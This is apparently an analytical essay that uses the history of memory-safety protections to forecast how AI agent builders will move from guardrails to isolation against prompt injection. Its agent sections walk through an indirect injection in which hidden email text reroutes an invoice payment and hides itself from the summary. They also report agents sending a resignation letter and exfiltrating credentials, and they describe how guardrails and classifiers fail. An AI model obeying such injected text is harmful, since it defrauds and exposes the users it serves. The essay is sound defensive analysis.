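# Why safer software architectures are adopted late: forecasting the move from guardrails to isolation in AI agents

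## What memory safety and prompt injection are

A program is memory-safe if it can read and write only the memory it is entitled to use at that moment. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, do not guarantee this, and attackers have exploited the resulting bugs for decades. Safer languages existed for much of that time. Prompt injection is a newer problem that affects AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, a browser or a shell to carry out tasks over several steps. An attacker writes text so that the agent reading it treats it as instructions. Companies that build agents can make such an attack less likely to work, or they can write ordinary code that limits what a hijacked agent can do. Security engineers tend to prefer the second approach where it is available, and the history of memory safety gives some idea of how long a preferred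 design can take to be adopted.

### Two kinds of memory error

A running program keeps both its data and the records it uses to track its own execution in numbered memory cells. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces this arrangement to the design John von Neumann described in 1945, in which a computer stores its instructions in the same memory as its data. The arrangement is efficient, but a mistake in handling data can change what the computer does next.

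A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, and the next 8 bytes hold the return address, which is the place in the code where the processor goes when the current function ends. If the program doesn't check the name's length and a user types 24 bytes, the last 8 replace the return address. A user who does this by accident crashes the program, but an attacker can choose those 8 bytes to control which code the processor runs next.

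In a use-after-free, the program accesses memory at the wrong time rather than in the wrong place. It stores an object in a block of memory and keeps a pointer, which holds the block's address. Later it frees the block but keeps the pointer. The memory manager then reuses the block for something else, such as text from a web page that the attacker controls. When the program follows the old pointer, it reads the attacker's text as if it were the original object. If that object held the address of a function to call, the attacker again chooses which code runs.

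*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, shows that either error can let an attacker not only take over the program but also read the contents of memory or change a single value. In the survey's example, that value records whether the user is an administrator. An attacker who changes it gains an administrator's powers while the program still runs only its own code.

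C and C++ permit all this because they leave checking lengths and freeing memory to the programmer. Their standards do not define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array. In return, the programmer gets speed, small programs and compilers for nearly every processor. Care alone has not been enough to prevent these bugs. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a bug in the Edge browser whose author had written a correct length check. However, a later step could change the size of the string after the check and before the program copied it, which made the check out of date.

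Java takes both jobs away from the programmer. It checks the bounds of every array access at run time, and a garbage collector reclaims a block only when no pointer to it remains, so the program can never follow an old pointer. The checks and the collector use time and memory that the core of an operating system often cannot spare. Rust, a language that came out of Mozilla, moves much of the work to the compiler, which tracks which part of the program owns each block and rejects any program in which a pointer could outlive its block. Rust still checks array bounds at run time where the compiler cannot prove an access safe. Chrome engineers looked into adding similar compile-time checks to C++ but found that the language "just isn't designed that way", according to Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021), which left them to choose between a slower C++ and a different language.

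Rust's guarantee does not fully cover blocks of code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot verify. They need these blocks to work with hardware or older C code. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of the Rust in Google's phone operating system is in such blocks, and that the team caught one buffer overflow there shortly before release. One bug in roughly 5 million lines of Rust is 0.2 per million, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The true gap may be smaller, because the Rust rate is based on a single bug and people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that Rust has fewer of these bugs.

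### The 70% finding

At a security conference in February 2019, Microsoft engineers said that around 70% of the company's security updates over the previous twelve years had fixed memory errors, according to Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety Problems*. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated the figure that July as a share of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigns a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws. In May 2020, the team behind Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, found the same share in its own records. Chromium's *Memory safety* counts 912 bugs of high or critical severity since 2015 and attributes about 70% of them to memory errors. Half of those memory errors, or roughly a third of all the serious bugs, were use-after-free bugs.

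The figure describes two companies with very large amounts of C and C++, though people often quote it as if it described all software. The two also counted differently. Microsoft included every flaw with a CVE, while Chromium included only the severe ones. A program written entirely in Java would have a far lower share. The finding was persuasive because Microsoft's share stayed near 70% for more than a decade, despite code review, training, automated analysis and a series of exploit mitigations, which make a memory bug harder to use in an attack but don't remove it.

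The number no longer holds for at least one large code base, Android, where memory errors fell below 20% of vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Vander Stoep credits a policy of writing new code in memory-safe languages.

### Prompt injection, and an invoice

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's work as a loop of steps. The model receives a prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may look up background material and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop starts again. After a few rounds, the input holds the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, in one continuous text with markers between the parts.

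Suppose a small-business owner uses an assistant with access to their email and bank account, and types "Summarise my unread email, and pay the invoice from the printing firm." The assistant calls the email tool, which returns three messages. The first is a note from a customer, and the second is the real invoice, for $1,200, with the printing firm's account number. The third is from an attacker and looks like a newsletter. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, the attacker has written that the printing firm has changed banks, given a new account number for the payment, and asked the assistant to leave this message out of the summary.

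The white letters hide the text only from the user. The email tool passes on plain characters, so the model's input contains the attacker's sentences beside the user's request, separated only by a marker. If the model follows them, its next tool call pays $1,200 to the attacker. The bank's software then receives a well-formed order from the user's assistant, with the user's permissions, while the user reads a summary of two emails.

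OpenAI found a similar attack against its own product, the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to search for injections. In a test, that model planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks. The company says a successful attack could also make the agent send money.

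The invoice case is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. The first examples were direct. Riley Goodside showed that an instruction submitted as text to translate could make the model ignore the translation task, and a day later Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

Willison chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025). Programmers can prevent SQL injection by specifying in advance which part of a query is data, so that the database engine never runs that part. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It predicts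 the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training can make it favour some passages over others, but it still predicts tokens in the same way. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Telling the assistant to ignore everything in the emails would not help the user with the invoice, because one of the emails contains the amount and the account number. Wang and colleagues call tasks like this context-dependent. They found that many defences look effective on standard tests because they suppress outside text, but fail on tasks that need it.

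### Defences that usually work and defences that enforce a rule

Szekeres and colleagues divide protections against memory errors into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic protections rely on randomness or a secret. Address space layout randomisation, for example, puts code and data at unpredictable positions, so an attacker who can overwrite a return address does not know what to write there. The attacker can still succeed with a lucky guess or a second bug that leaks an address. Deterministic protections, such as bounds checking, use a monitor built into the hardware or added to the code, which halts the program when it is about to break a rule. According to Szekeres and colleagues, an attack always has some chance of succeeding against a probabilistic protection, while a deterministic protection can, but does not always, reduce that chance to zero.

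The second sign is ≥ rather than = because a rule stops only what it covers. Modern processors can refuse, without exception, to execute anything in memory marked as data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which the rule allows to run.

A defence that stops most attacks can still be unsafe, because an attacker can try again. If a single attempt gets through with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* independent attempts gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a filter that stops 99% of injections, *p* is 0.01, so the probability that at least one attempt gets through is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. For this reason, Willison (2025) says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that 99% is a failing grade in application security. Real attempts are not independent, though. Resending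 a blocked email will probably fail, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Microsoft (2025) also uses "probabilistic" and "deterministic" to describe its defences against indirect prompt injection, but with a shift in meaning. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely but may miss some instances, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. In memory protection, the defender adds the randomness on purpose and can calculate the odds of a correct guess from the number of possible positions. Nobody can calculate how often a model will treat an email as an instruction, so testers have to measure it using the attacks they have thought of so far. Removing the randomness from the model's choice of words would not solve this, because an email that triggered the error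 once would then trigger it every time.

In the invoice example, a classifier that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions and a warning in the assistant's prompt are both probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence could sit in the payment software and release money only to accounts the user has approved. Even if the attacker's email completely fooled the model, the payment would still fail. But the rule only restricts where payments go, so the same email could still make the assistant forward the invoice to a stranger, and a dishonest supplier on the approved list could still inflate a bill. The rule also adds work for the user, who has to stop and approve the new account when the printing firm really does change banks.

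This payment rule does less than a memory-safe language. Java prevents the bug from arising, whereas the payment rule lets the injection happen and blocks one of its consequences. Microsoft similarly likens the limits it places on AI systems to exploit mitigations, and it describes reliable detection of injections as an open research problem.

### The choice for agent builders

Probabilistic defences for agents are called guardrails: safety training, classifiers and warnings in the prompt. Isolation designs instead use ordinary code, not the model, to fix what the agent can reach or do. Microsoft says deterministic defences are preferable where possible, and David C urges developers to put them first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that any probabilistic defence "has a non-zero miss rate". OpenAI's account of Atlas differs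 in emphasis, calling deterministic guarantees "challenging" for this problem and describing a cycle of finding new attacks and retraining the model against them.

Agreement on the better technique was not enough to eliminate memory errors. Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting vulnerable programs in safe languages the most obvious solution, but also unrealistic, because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed and some programs needed low-level control. Builders of agents have less old code to protect, but their users want an assistant that can pay any invoice without asking. These builders might make isolation the main defence, on by default in the products most people use, if it becomes cheap enough or easy enough to build with, if a serious theft forces them to, or if a regulator or a large customer demands it.

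## How long past protections took to become standard

A protection's adoption lag is the time from its first working version until a mainstream product turns it on by default. In between, it usually ships as an option that few people turn on. After that, it can take years to reach most of the products in use, old and new.

Address randomisation took between two and nearly 22 years to become standard, depending on whose default counts. PaX, a Linux security project, introduced it in July 2001, according to SSTIC's *20 Years of PaX* (2012). OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers concentrate on security, turned it on by default in version 3.4, released in November 2003. Linux followed in 2005 and Windows Vista in early 2007. But Vista randomised only the code that came with Windows. Other companies' programs got the protection only if their developers chose an option when building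 them, according to *Windows ISV Software Security Defenses* (Howard, Miller and colleagues, 2010). Full randomisation also requires a main program that can run from any address. Ubuntu made that the default in version 16.10, released in October 2016, according to the Ubuntu Wiki. FreeBSD turned randomisation on in 2023.

Adoption can also be measured by the share of machines in use that have a protection. Windows XP never had address randomisation, and about half of the world's desktop computers still ran XP at the start of 2011, ten years after PaX. If owners replace their machines at a steady rate and each machine lasts *L* years, half of them will have a new feature *L*/2 years after it becomes standard on new machines, which adds three years for a six-year life. Protections that need a new processor have to wait for these replacements, while others can reach existing machines sooner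 through a software update.

For a forecast, the most useful stage is when a protection is turned on by default, because release notes usually give the date and the default applies to the many users who never change a setting.

### Protections added around existing code

A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places between a function's local data and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address overwrites the canary first, and a check just before the function returns detects the change and stops the program. On 18 December 1997, *StackGuard* (Cowan, 1997) announced a compiler that added this protection. Cowan, Pu and colleagues (1998) later reported that protected programs needed no changes to their source code and worked with existing libraries.

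The day after the announcement, Cowan (1997) conceded on the same mailing list that StackGuard protected only the return address. Another researcher, Steve Bellovin, had recalled an early Unix login program that kept its "logged in" flag beside an input buffer, where a canary would not have protected it. A canary also can't detect an attack that changes the return address without overwriting the canary itself.

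Microsoft added a check similar to StackGuard's to its compiler in 2002. OpenBSD 3.3 turned on IBM Research's version, ProPolice, across the whole system in May 2003, as eWeek's *OpenBSD Gets Harder to Crack* reported. A comparison of Windows versions by Sotirov and Dowd (2008) lists canaries in Windows XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft released in August 2004, nearly seven years after StackGuard.

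*W^X*, a history on isopenbsdsecu.re by a critic of OpenBSD, traces non-executable memory, which the processor will not run as code, to an optional setting for the stack in Solaris in January 1997. A developer known as Solar Designer wrote a similar patch for Linux that April. Four months later he described a way around it, in which the attacker calls library code already in memory. PaX extended the protection from the stack to other data, and Cowan (2001) dates its announcement to 28 October 2000. Intel-compatible processors of the time could not mark individual pages of memory as non-executable, so PaX simulated the feature in software.

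Microsoft relied on newer processors that could mark memory as non-executable, and shipped the protection as Data Execution Prevention (DEP) in XP Service Pack 2. The history on PaX's own site calls this "four years late". By then Solar Designer's workaround had been public for seven years. Late adoption left users unprotected for years, and attackers already knew how to respond when the protection arrived.

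Address randomisation makes that response harder by hiding where the library code is. But Szekeres and colleagues list six attacks from 2011 and 2012 that got past both protections by leaking an address and then reusing existing code. The targets included Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR* quotes the lead PaX developer as saying in 2013 that randomisation "was always meant to be a temporary measure". He had earlier attributed its survival to its low overhead rather than to how much it achieved.

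Control-flow integrity determines in advance where each indirect call or jump in a program may go, and checks the destination before each one runs. Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed it in 2005. In 2014, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues still found no widely used technique that enforced it. Microsoft built a coarse version, Control Flow Guard, into Windows 10 in 2015.

Precise checking requires analyzing the whole program at once, but most programs load libraries that other people compiled separately. Practical versions therefore accept a wide set of destinations, often every function the program calls indirectly. An attacker can still substitute one permitted function for another, or change plain data such as the record of who is an administrator.

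### Protections that needed new structure, new chips or new code

A browser sandbox runs the code that interprets web pages in a separate process with few permissions. An attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to reach the user's files. In 1996, researchers at Berkeley built Janus, which confined the helper programs that browsers launched to open downloaded documents. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, adopted a similar design in 2002, separating its privileged code from the rest. Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a sandbox on by default.

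Older browsers ran everything in one process, so their developers had to split them into separate processes before they could confine the risky parts. Google was building a new browser and could split it from the start. The sandbox doesn't fix the memory bug, and a hijacked process can still misuse whatever it legitimately holds, such as the contents of the page. Browser sandboxing is the case in this section that most resembles containing an AI agent.

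Memory tagging gives each small block of memory a tag and puts a matching tag in every pointer to the block. The processor halts the program when the two differ. Arm's version has 16 possible tags, so a stray pointer with a random tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, and an attacker who learns the tags can improve those odds. Oracle shipped a form of tagging in its SPARC M7 server processor in 2015. Google offered Arm's version as a developer option on the Pixel 8 in 2023. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, keeps tagging always on for the operating system's core and more than 70 other system processes, and adds measures to keep the tags secret.

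CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, gives each pointer its own bounds and permissions, along with a hidden validity bit that ordinary code cannot forge. Existing C and C++ programs need few changes to use it. CHERI does not stop a program from mistaking one type of object for another, which can let an attacker put one valid pointer where another belongs. It also needs additional mechanisms to protect against dangling pointers.

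*It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have adapted large programs, including the FreeBSD operating system and the KDE desktop, to run on Arm's experimental CHERI processor, Morello. Watson and colleagues expected the first commercial CHERI products, small embedded controllers, as early as 2026. No mainstream phone or computer has CHERI on by default.

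Cyclone and CCured, both from about 2002, were early attempts to make C safe by storing each pointer together with its bounds. Szekeres and colleagues judged them impractical for large code bases because programmers had to annotate their source code. The larger pointers also changed how data was laid out in memory, so the new code could not easily work with precompiled libraries.

Rust reached version 1.0 in 2015. Android added support for it in operating system code in 2021, Linux did the same in December 2022, and Microsoft put some Rust into the Windows kernel in 2023. Rust counts as a default here once a mainstream product ships with some system code written in it, because a language can't be switched on like a setting. Memory-safety bugs remain in the C and C++ code that hasn't been replaced, and mistakes in Rust's unsafe blocks can still cause them.

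### The dates side by side

| Protection | First working version | An early shipment | On by default in a mainstream product | Lag (years) | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | PaX, October 2000 | OpenBSD 3.2, November 2002 | Windows XP SP2, August 2004 (Windows' own programs) | 4 | Processor support; few programs |
| Address randomisation | PaX, July 2001 | OpenBSD 3.4, November 2003 | Windows Vista, early 2007 (Windows' own code) | 5.5 | Build settings |
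| Stack canaries | StackGuard, December 1997 | Microsoft's compiler, 2002 | Windows XP SP2, August 2004 | 7 | Recompiling |
| Control-flow integrity | Abadi and colleagues, 2005 | Windows 8.1 update, 2014 | Windows 10, 2015 (coarse version) | 10 | Recompiling |
| Memory tagging | SPARC M7, 2015 | Pixel 8, 2023 (developer option) | iPhone 17, September 2025 | 10 | New processors; memory allocators |
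| Browser sandbox | Janus, 1996 | Internet Explorer 7 on Vista, 2007 (limits on writing) | Chrome, September 2008 | 12 | Splitting the program into processes |
| CHERI | Research processor, 2014 | Morello test boards, 2022 | None | 12 so far | New processors; recompiling; some source changes |
| Safe systems languages | Cyclone and CCured, 2002 | Firefox, 2016 (Rust) | Android, 2021 (Rust, in some components) | 19 | Rewriting, or new code only |

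The median time for a protection to become standard is ten years. It stays at ten however long CHERI takes, but it depends on the starting date chosen for each protection. Watson and colleagues say that developers of fast, low-level software had no memory-safe language they could use until Rust became viable. On that view, Cyclone and CCured were experiments, and the lag for languages should be measured from Rust 1.0. That lag then falls from 19 years to six, and the median falls to eight and a half.

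Protections that left source code unchanged tended to spread sooner. Canaries, non-executable memory and address randomisation took four to seven years to become standard, while the browser sandbox, which required restructuring a program, took 12. Watson and colleagues also say weaker mitigations succeeded because they add less overhead and leave existing source code unchanged. Szekeres and colleagues found that protections with more than about 10% overhead rarely spread.

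Eight cases are too few to separate these causes. The protections that required the least work from programmers also tended to be weak and have low overhead. Two of the three short lags ended on the same day, with the release of XP Service Pack 2, which followed a run of damaging Windows worms, so they are closer to one observation than two.

Control-flow integrity doesn't fit the pattern well either, since Microsoft's version needed only recompiling and still took ten years. Memory tagging needed few source changes but took just as long because it had to wait for new processors. A better predictor may be whether one company can turn the protection on without breaking other developers' programs.

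In November 2000, PaX's developers added a stricter form of non-executable memory, a rule that stopped a program from making memory executable after writing to it. Browsers routinely break that rule because they compile scripts into machine code while running. According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Mandatory W^X in userland*, OpenBSD's leader objected in 2003 that PaX's rule violated the standard for Unix-like systems. OpenBSD made its own version the default only in 2016, and Microsoft added a comparable feature to Windows in 2017. PaX's developers had introduced the basic and stricter protections within weeks of each other, but the basic one reached Windows in four years and the stricter one took more than 16.

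### Available, but not on

Microsoft could add protections to Windows, but it could not rebuild other developers' programs to use them. In July 2010, almost six years after Data Execution Prevention (DEP) became available, the security firm Secunia examined popular third-party Windows applications. At least half used neither DEP nor address randomisation, according to Krebs on Security's *Top Apps Largely Forgo Windows Security Protections* (2010). Those programs included QuickTime, OpenOffice, VLC and Java.

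Microsoft surveyed 41 popular applications the next year, including some of its own. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Blames Poor Development Practices For Security Risks* reports that 71% fully enabled DEP but only 34% fully enabled randomisation. Threatpost's *Microsoft Cites Progress in SDL Report, Advocates More Adoption of ASLR, DEP* adds that another 46% enabled randomisation for some of their files. Partial support can still leave an application exposed, because a single library at a fixed address can give an attacker all the code needed. All the browsers surveyed had full support, but only 30% of browser plug-ins did, and plug-ins load into the browser's own memory.

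Neither expense nor effort explains these numbers. Howard and colleagues called the Windows defences "essentially free", and for most programs, enabling DEP and randomisation only required setting two build options and testing the result. Developers had little reason to do even that before their tools did it for them. Microsoft's linker turned randomisation on by default starting with Visual Studio 2010.

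Microsoft sometimes left its own protections off by default. SEHOP, which guards the records that a program uses to handle errors, worked without recompiling programs. According to Howard and colleagues, Microsoft still disabled it by default on Vista and Windows 7 for fear of breaking programs, but enabled it on the server editions. Sotirov and Dowd show the same split for DEP. Windows Server applied it to every program unless an administrator made an exception, while XP and Vista did not. Because a company can truthfully announce a protection years before most of its customers benefit, anyone making a forecast about AI agents has to specify whether they are predicting the announcement or the point at which most customers are protected.

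### The protections that never arrived

Any table of adoption lags overrepresents protections that succeeded, because a protection that nobody adopted has no lag to measure. CHERI is the only one above whose adoption is unfinished, but there are many others. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues compared 14 techniques and variants, of which industry had deployed four: read-only code, non-executable data, canaries and basic address randomisation.

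Four of the other ten have spread in some form in the 13 years since. Ubuntu made full randomisation of main programs a default in 2016, and Watson and colleagues list control-flow integrity and protected stacks, the basis of the other three, among current industry practice. The remaining six were the most ambitious designs, aimed at a wider range of attacks, such as changes to plain data, and none is now a mainstream default. Research papers contain many more abandoned designs than this sample does, so the true success rate is probably below four in ten. Applying the ten-year median to a new design assumes that it will be among the successes.

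Start dates are also debatable. Non-executable memory took four years to become standard if counted from PaX, but almost eight if counted from the Solaris setting, which covered only the stack. The site isopenbsdsecu.re dates Solar Designer's Linux patch to April 1997 on one page and July 1998 on another. It also disputes OpenBSD's claim to be the first widely used system with address randomisation by default, because two security-focused versions of Linux that included PaX may have had as many users. These differences mostly change a lag by a few years, which matters for the shortest cases but hardly affects the languages.

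Watson and colleagues expect deterministic memory safety to become nearly universal in newly deployed ordinary systems between 2038 and 2047, about 36 to 45 years after Cyclone and CCured. They expect security-critical systems to get there about a decade earlier. Both estimates assume current trends continue. They say regulation, a major attack or automatic translation of C into Rust could speed up adoption, but in February 2025 they thought it unclear when or even whether such translation would succeed. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the later dates now look too pessimistic for code that someone is willing to pay to convert.

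### When a protection's assumptions change

A protection can be on by default everywhere and still stop working when the systems around it change. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) defines this fragility as a defence's susceptibility to failure when assumptions about where it runs, what attackers can do or which other defences are present no longer fully hold.

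The researchers represent an attack as a graph. Each point is something the attacker knows or can do, such as the location of some code or the ability to write to memory, and each arrow is a step from one point to another. A defence removes certain arrows. Software then searches for any remaining route from a memory bug to a goal, such as running arbitrary code. They entered 40 representative defences and repeated the search under different conditions.

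One condition was a move from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most machine learning. Control-flow integrity guards the pointers that tell a program where to go next. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not alter the code itself, because ordinary processors have long been able to make code read-only. Many GPUs lack that protection, so an attacker can overwrite the code without touching the pointers. In the model, this made every defence against control-flow hijacking fragile. Defences that enforce memory safety directly were unaffected because they stop the invalid write itself.

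The study also tested a mixture of old and new code, which can be open to an attack that either part alone would resist. Suppose a team protects its C code with control-flow integrity and rewrites part of the program in Rust. An attacker uses a bug in the C code to overwrite a function pointer that the Rust code will later call. The C code's checks never run because only the Rust code calls the pointer, and the Rust code doesn't check it because Rust's rules are supposed to guarantee that it is valid. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this attack, and the same route appeared in the study's model even with one of the strongest forms of control-flow integrity in use.

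Jacobs and colleagues then looked for protections for C that would close this gap. They found 55 minimal combinations that blocked every attack in the model when the whole program was in C, but only four remained safe when the program also contained Rust. Those four prevent invalid pointers from existing. Most of the others allow them and check them only when the C code uses them, which is too late if Rust uses them first. CCured blocks every modelled attack in an all-C program but is among the designs that fail in a mixed one.

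The study analyzes designs and does not measure how often real attackers succeed. It also assumes that nothing separates the program's Rust code from its C or C++ code, so a sandbox between them could block the attack. But this mixture is normal in Android, Windows and Linux, where engineers add Rust to old C and C++ code over many years. An agent could develop a similar gap if the guard on one tool treats text from an unguarded tool as safe. In response, Rust's developers have acknowledged that Rust code also needs to support control-flow integrity, so that a team can gain security before it finishes a rewrite.

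## How guardrails for AI agents work and how well they hold

Like canaries and address randomisation, guardrails leave the underlying flaw in place, but a company can add them without rebuilding its product. If guardrails come to stop nearly every attack, vendors will have little reason to accept the limits of isolation. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how well guardrails work now and how fast they are improving.

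### Four ways to stop the forged bank details

In the invoice example, the attacker emails a false account number for the printing firm and asks the assistant to leave the email out of its summary. Developers can train the model to resist such instructions, mark the email as untrusted, scan it, or check the resulting payment.

Training usually teaches the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for settling conflicts between sources. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in outside content. A developer might build thousands of practice inboxes with planted commands, then reward the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the commands. A model trained this way should keep the attacker's message in the summary, since an email has no authority to change what the user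 asked for. The account number is harder to handle because the assistant has to take facts from outside content, even though it should not take orders from it, and "we have changed banks" looks like a fact. The hierarchy does not settle which of two emails has the right number.

The hierarchy also fails when the attacker gets the user to submit the text. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude had no reason under the hierarchy to refuse it.

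Marking, or spotlighting, makes outside text easier for the model to recognise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main defences. Before the three emails reach the model, ordinary software might insert an unusual character between the words, and the developer's prompt would tell the model to read text containing this character but never obey it. Because the mark runs through the whole email, an attacker cannot simply fake the end of the marked passage. However, the defence still depends on the model following the prompt, and the mark does not help it tell the real invoice from the forged notice, because both carry it.

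An input classifier is a separate model, often small and fast, that reads each email before the assistant does and estimates how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software removes the email or warns the assistant. An output classifier checks what the assistant writes and might block a reply that contains a password. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes input checks, called probes, that run in many of the company's products.

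Setting a classifier's threshold means trading missed attacks against false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 99% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary mail. It will flag about 100 harmless emails for each attack it catches. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. Some of the wrongly flagged emails would matter to the user, because a printing firm's real notice of a new bank account reads much like a forged one.

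The last check comes just before the payment. A second model compares the proposed action with the user's request and blocks it if they don't match. Claude Code's auto mode, now its default permission setting, combines this kind of reviewer with the probes and replaces many of the approval prompts that users used to click through. Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. The catch rate for deliberate attacks could be higher or lower.

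The reviewer also needs enough information to judge a payment. If it sees only the request and the proposed payment, the attacker's email cannot mislead it, but the payment looks correct because the user did ask to pay the printing firm $1,200. If it reads the emails to check the account number, the attacker's text can mislead it.

### Why vendors rely on them

Guardrails don't require a new architecture. A developer can add a classifier in front of an existing agent, and the model comes already trained to resist attacks. Upgrading to a better model brings newer training without any security work by the developer. Guardrails therefore avoid the main obstacle to the adoption of Data Execution Prevention, which was that other software companies were slow to turn it on.

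Guardrails also let the agent keep all its functions. The approved-accounts rule interrupts the user every time a supplier changes banks, whereas an assistant with good judgement could check earlier correspondence and ask the user only if the notice of the change came from an unfamiliar address.

Guardrails that use a model to review an agent's actions can catch harms that nobody wrote a rule for. In one test, OpenAI's Atlas agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Few developers would think to forbid resignation letters, and a rule about permitted recipients would probably allow an email to the chief executive. A reviewing model could still detect that the user had not asked for a resignation letter.

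The best argument for guardrails is how quickly they have improved. Syed and colleagues cite an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attackers hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. The Decoder reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 4.7% of the time, and attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. By May 2026, Anthropic reported rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. The tests may differ in detail, but so large a fall in about six months is hard to explain without a real improvement. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic described the next major model, Opus 5, as "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

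OpenAI's reported attack success rates are higher than Anthropic's and have fallen more slowly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* reports that in October OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect attacks at 97.13%, meaning 2.87% succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. OpenAI used its own attacks in its own test environments, so these figures do not show that its models are weaker than Anthropic's.

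### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt on Opus 4.7 independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic reports 5 to 6%. Rounding alone may explain the difference, because "roughly 0.1%" could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% over 100 independent attempts.

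If the true rate is close to 0.1%, the gap means the attempts were not independent. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. A single attempt then succeeds 0.1% of the time on average. At least one of a hundred attempts succeeds in 63% of the weak scenarios, or 6.3% of all scenarios. Most of the extra attempts are made in scenarios where the attack cannot work.

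For Opus 4.5, this effect is too large for rounding to explain. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%.

Adaptation should push the result the other way, and we cannot separate the effects using only two published percentages. A result below 9.5% is therefore no evidence that adaptation is ineffective, and it is a poor basis for estimating what 1,000 attempts would achieve.

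On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The system card also reports the underlying counts, which are five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent, a 0.07% rate would give 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after fifteen. This matches the reported figures, but five successes are too few to establish much.

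Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes, rather than trying the same person 100 times. If a million assistants read the forged notice and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 1,000, whether or not the failures are independent. At $1,200 per victim, the attacker collects $1.2 million. Spam filters would stop many copies, and vendors would respond once they noticed the thefts, but a failure rate that seems negligible to one user can still make the attack profitable.

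### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate protection

For the newer benchmark, Gray Swan collected attacks from public competitions, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked against several models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. Fable 5.1 had the best result, with an attack success rate of 1.0% after fifteen attempts. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

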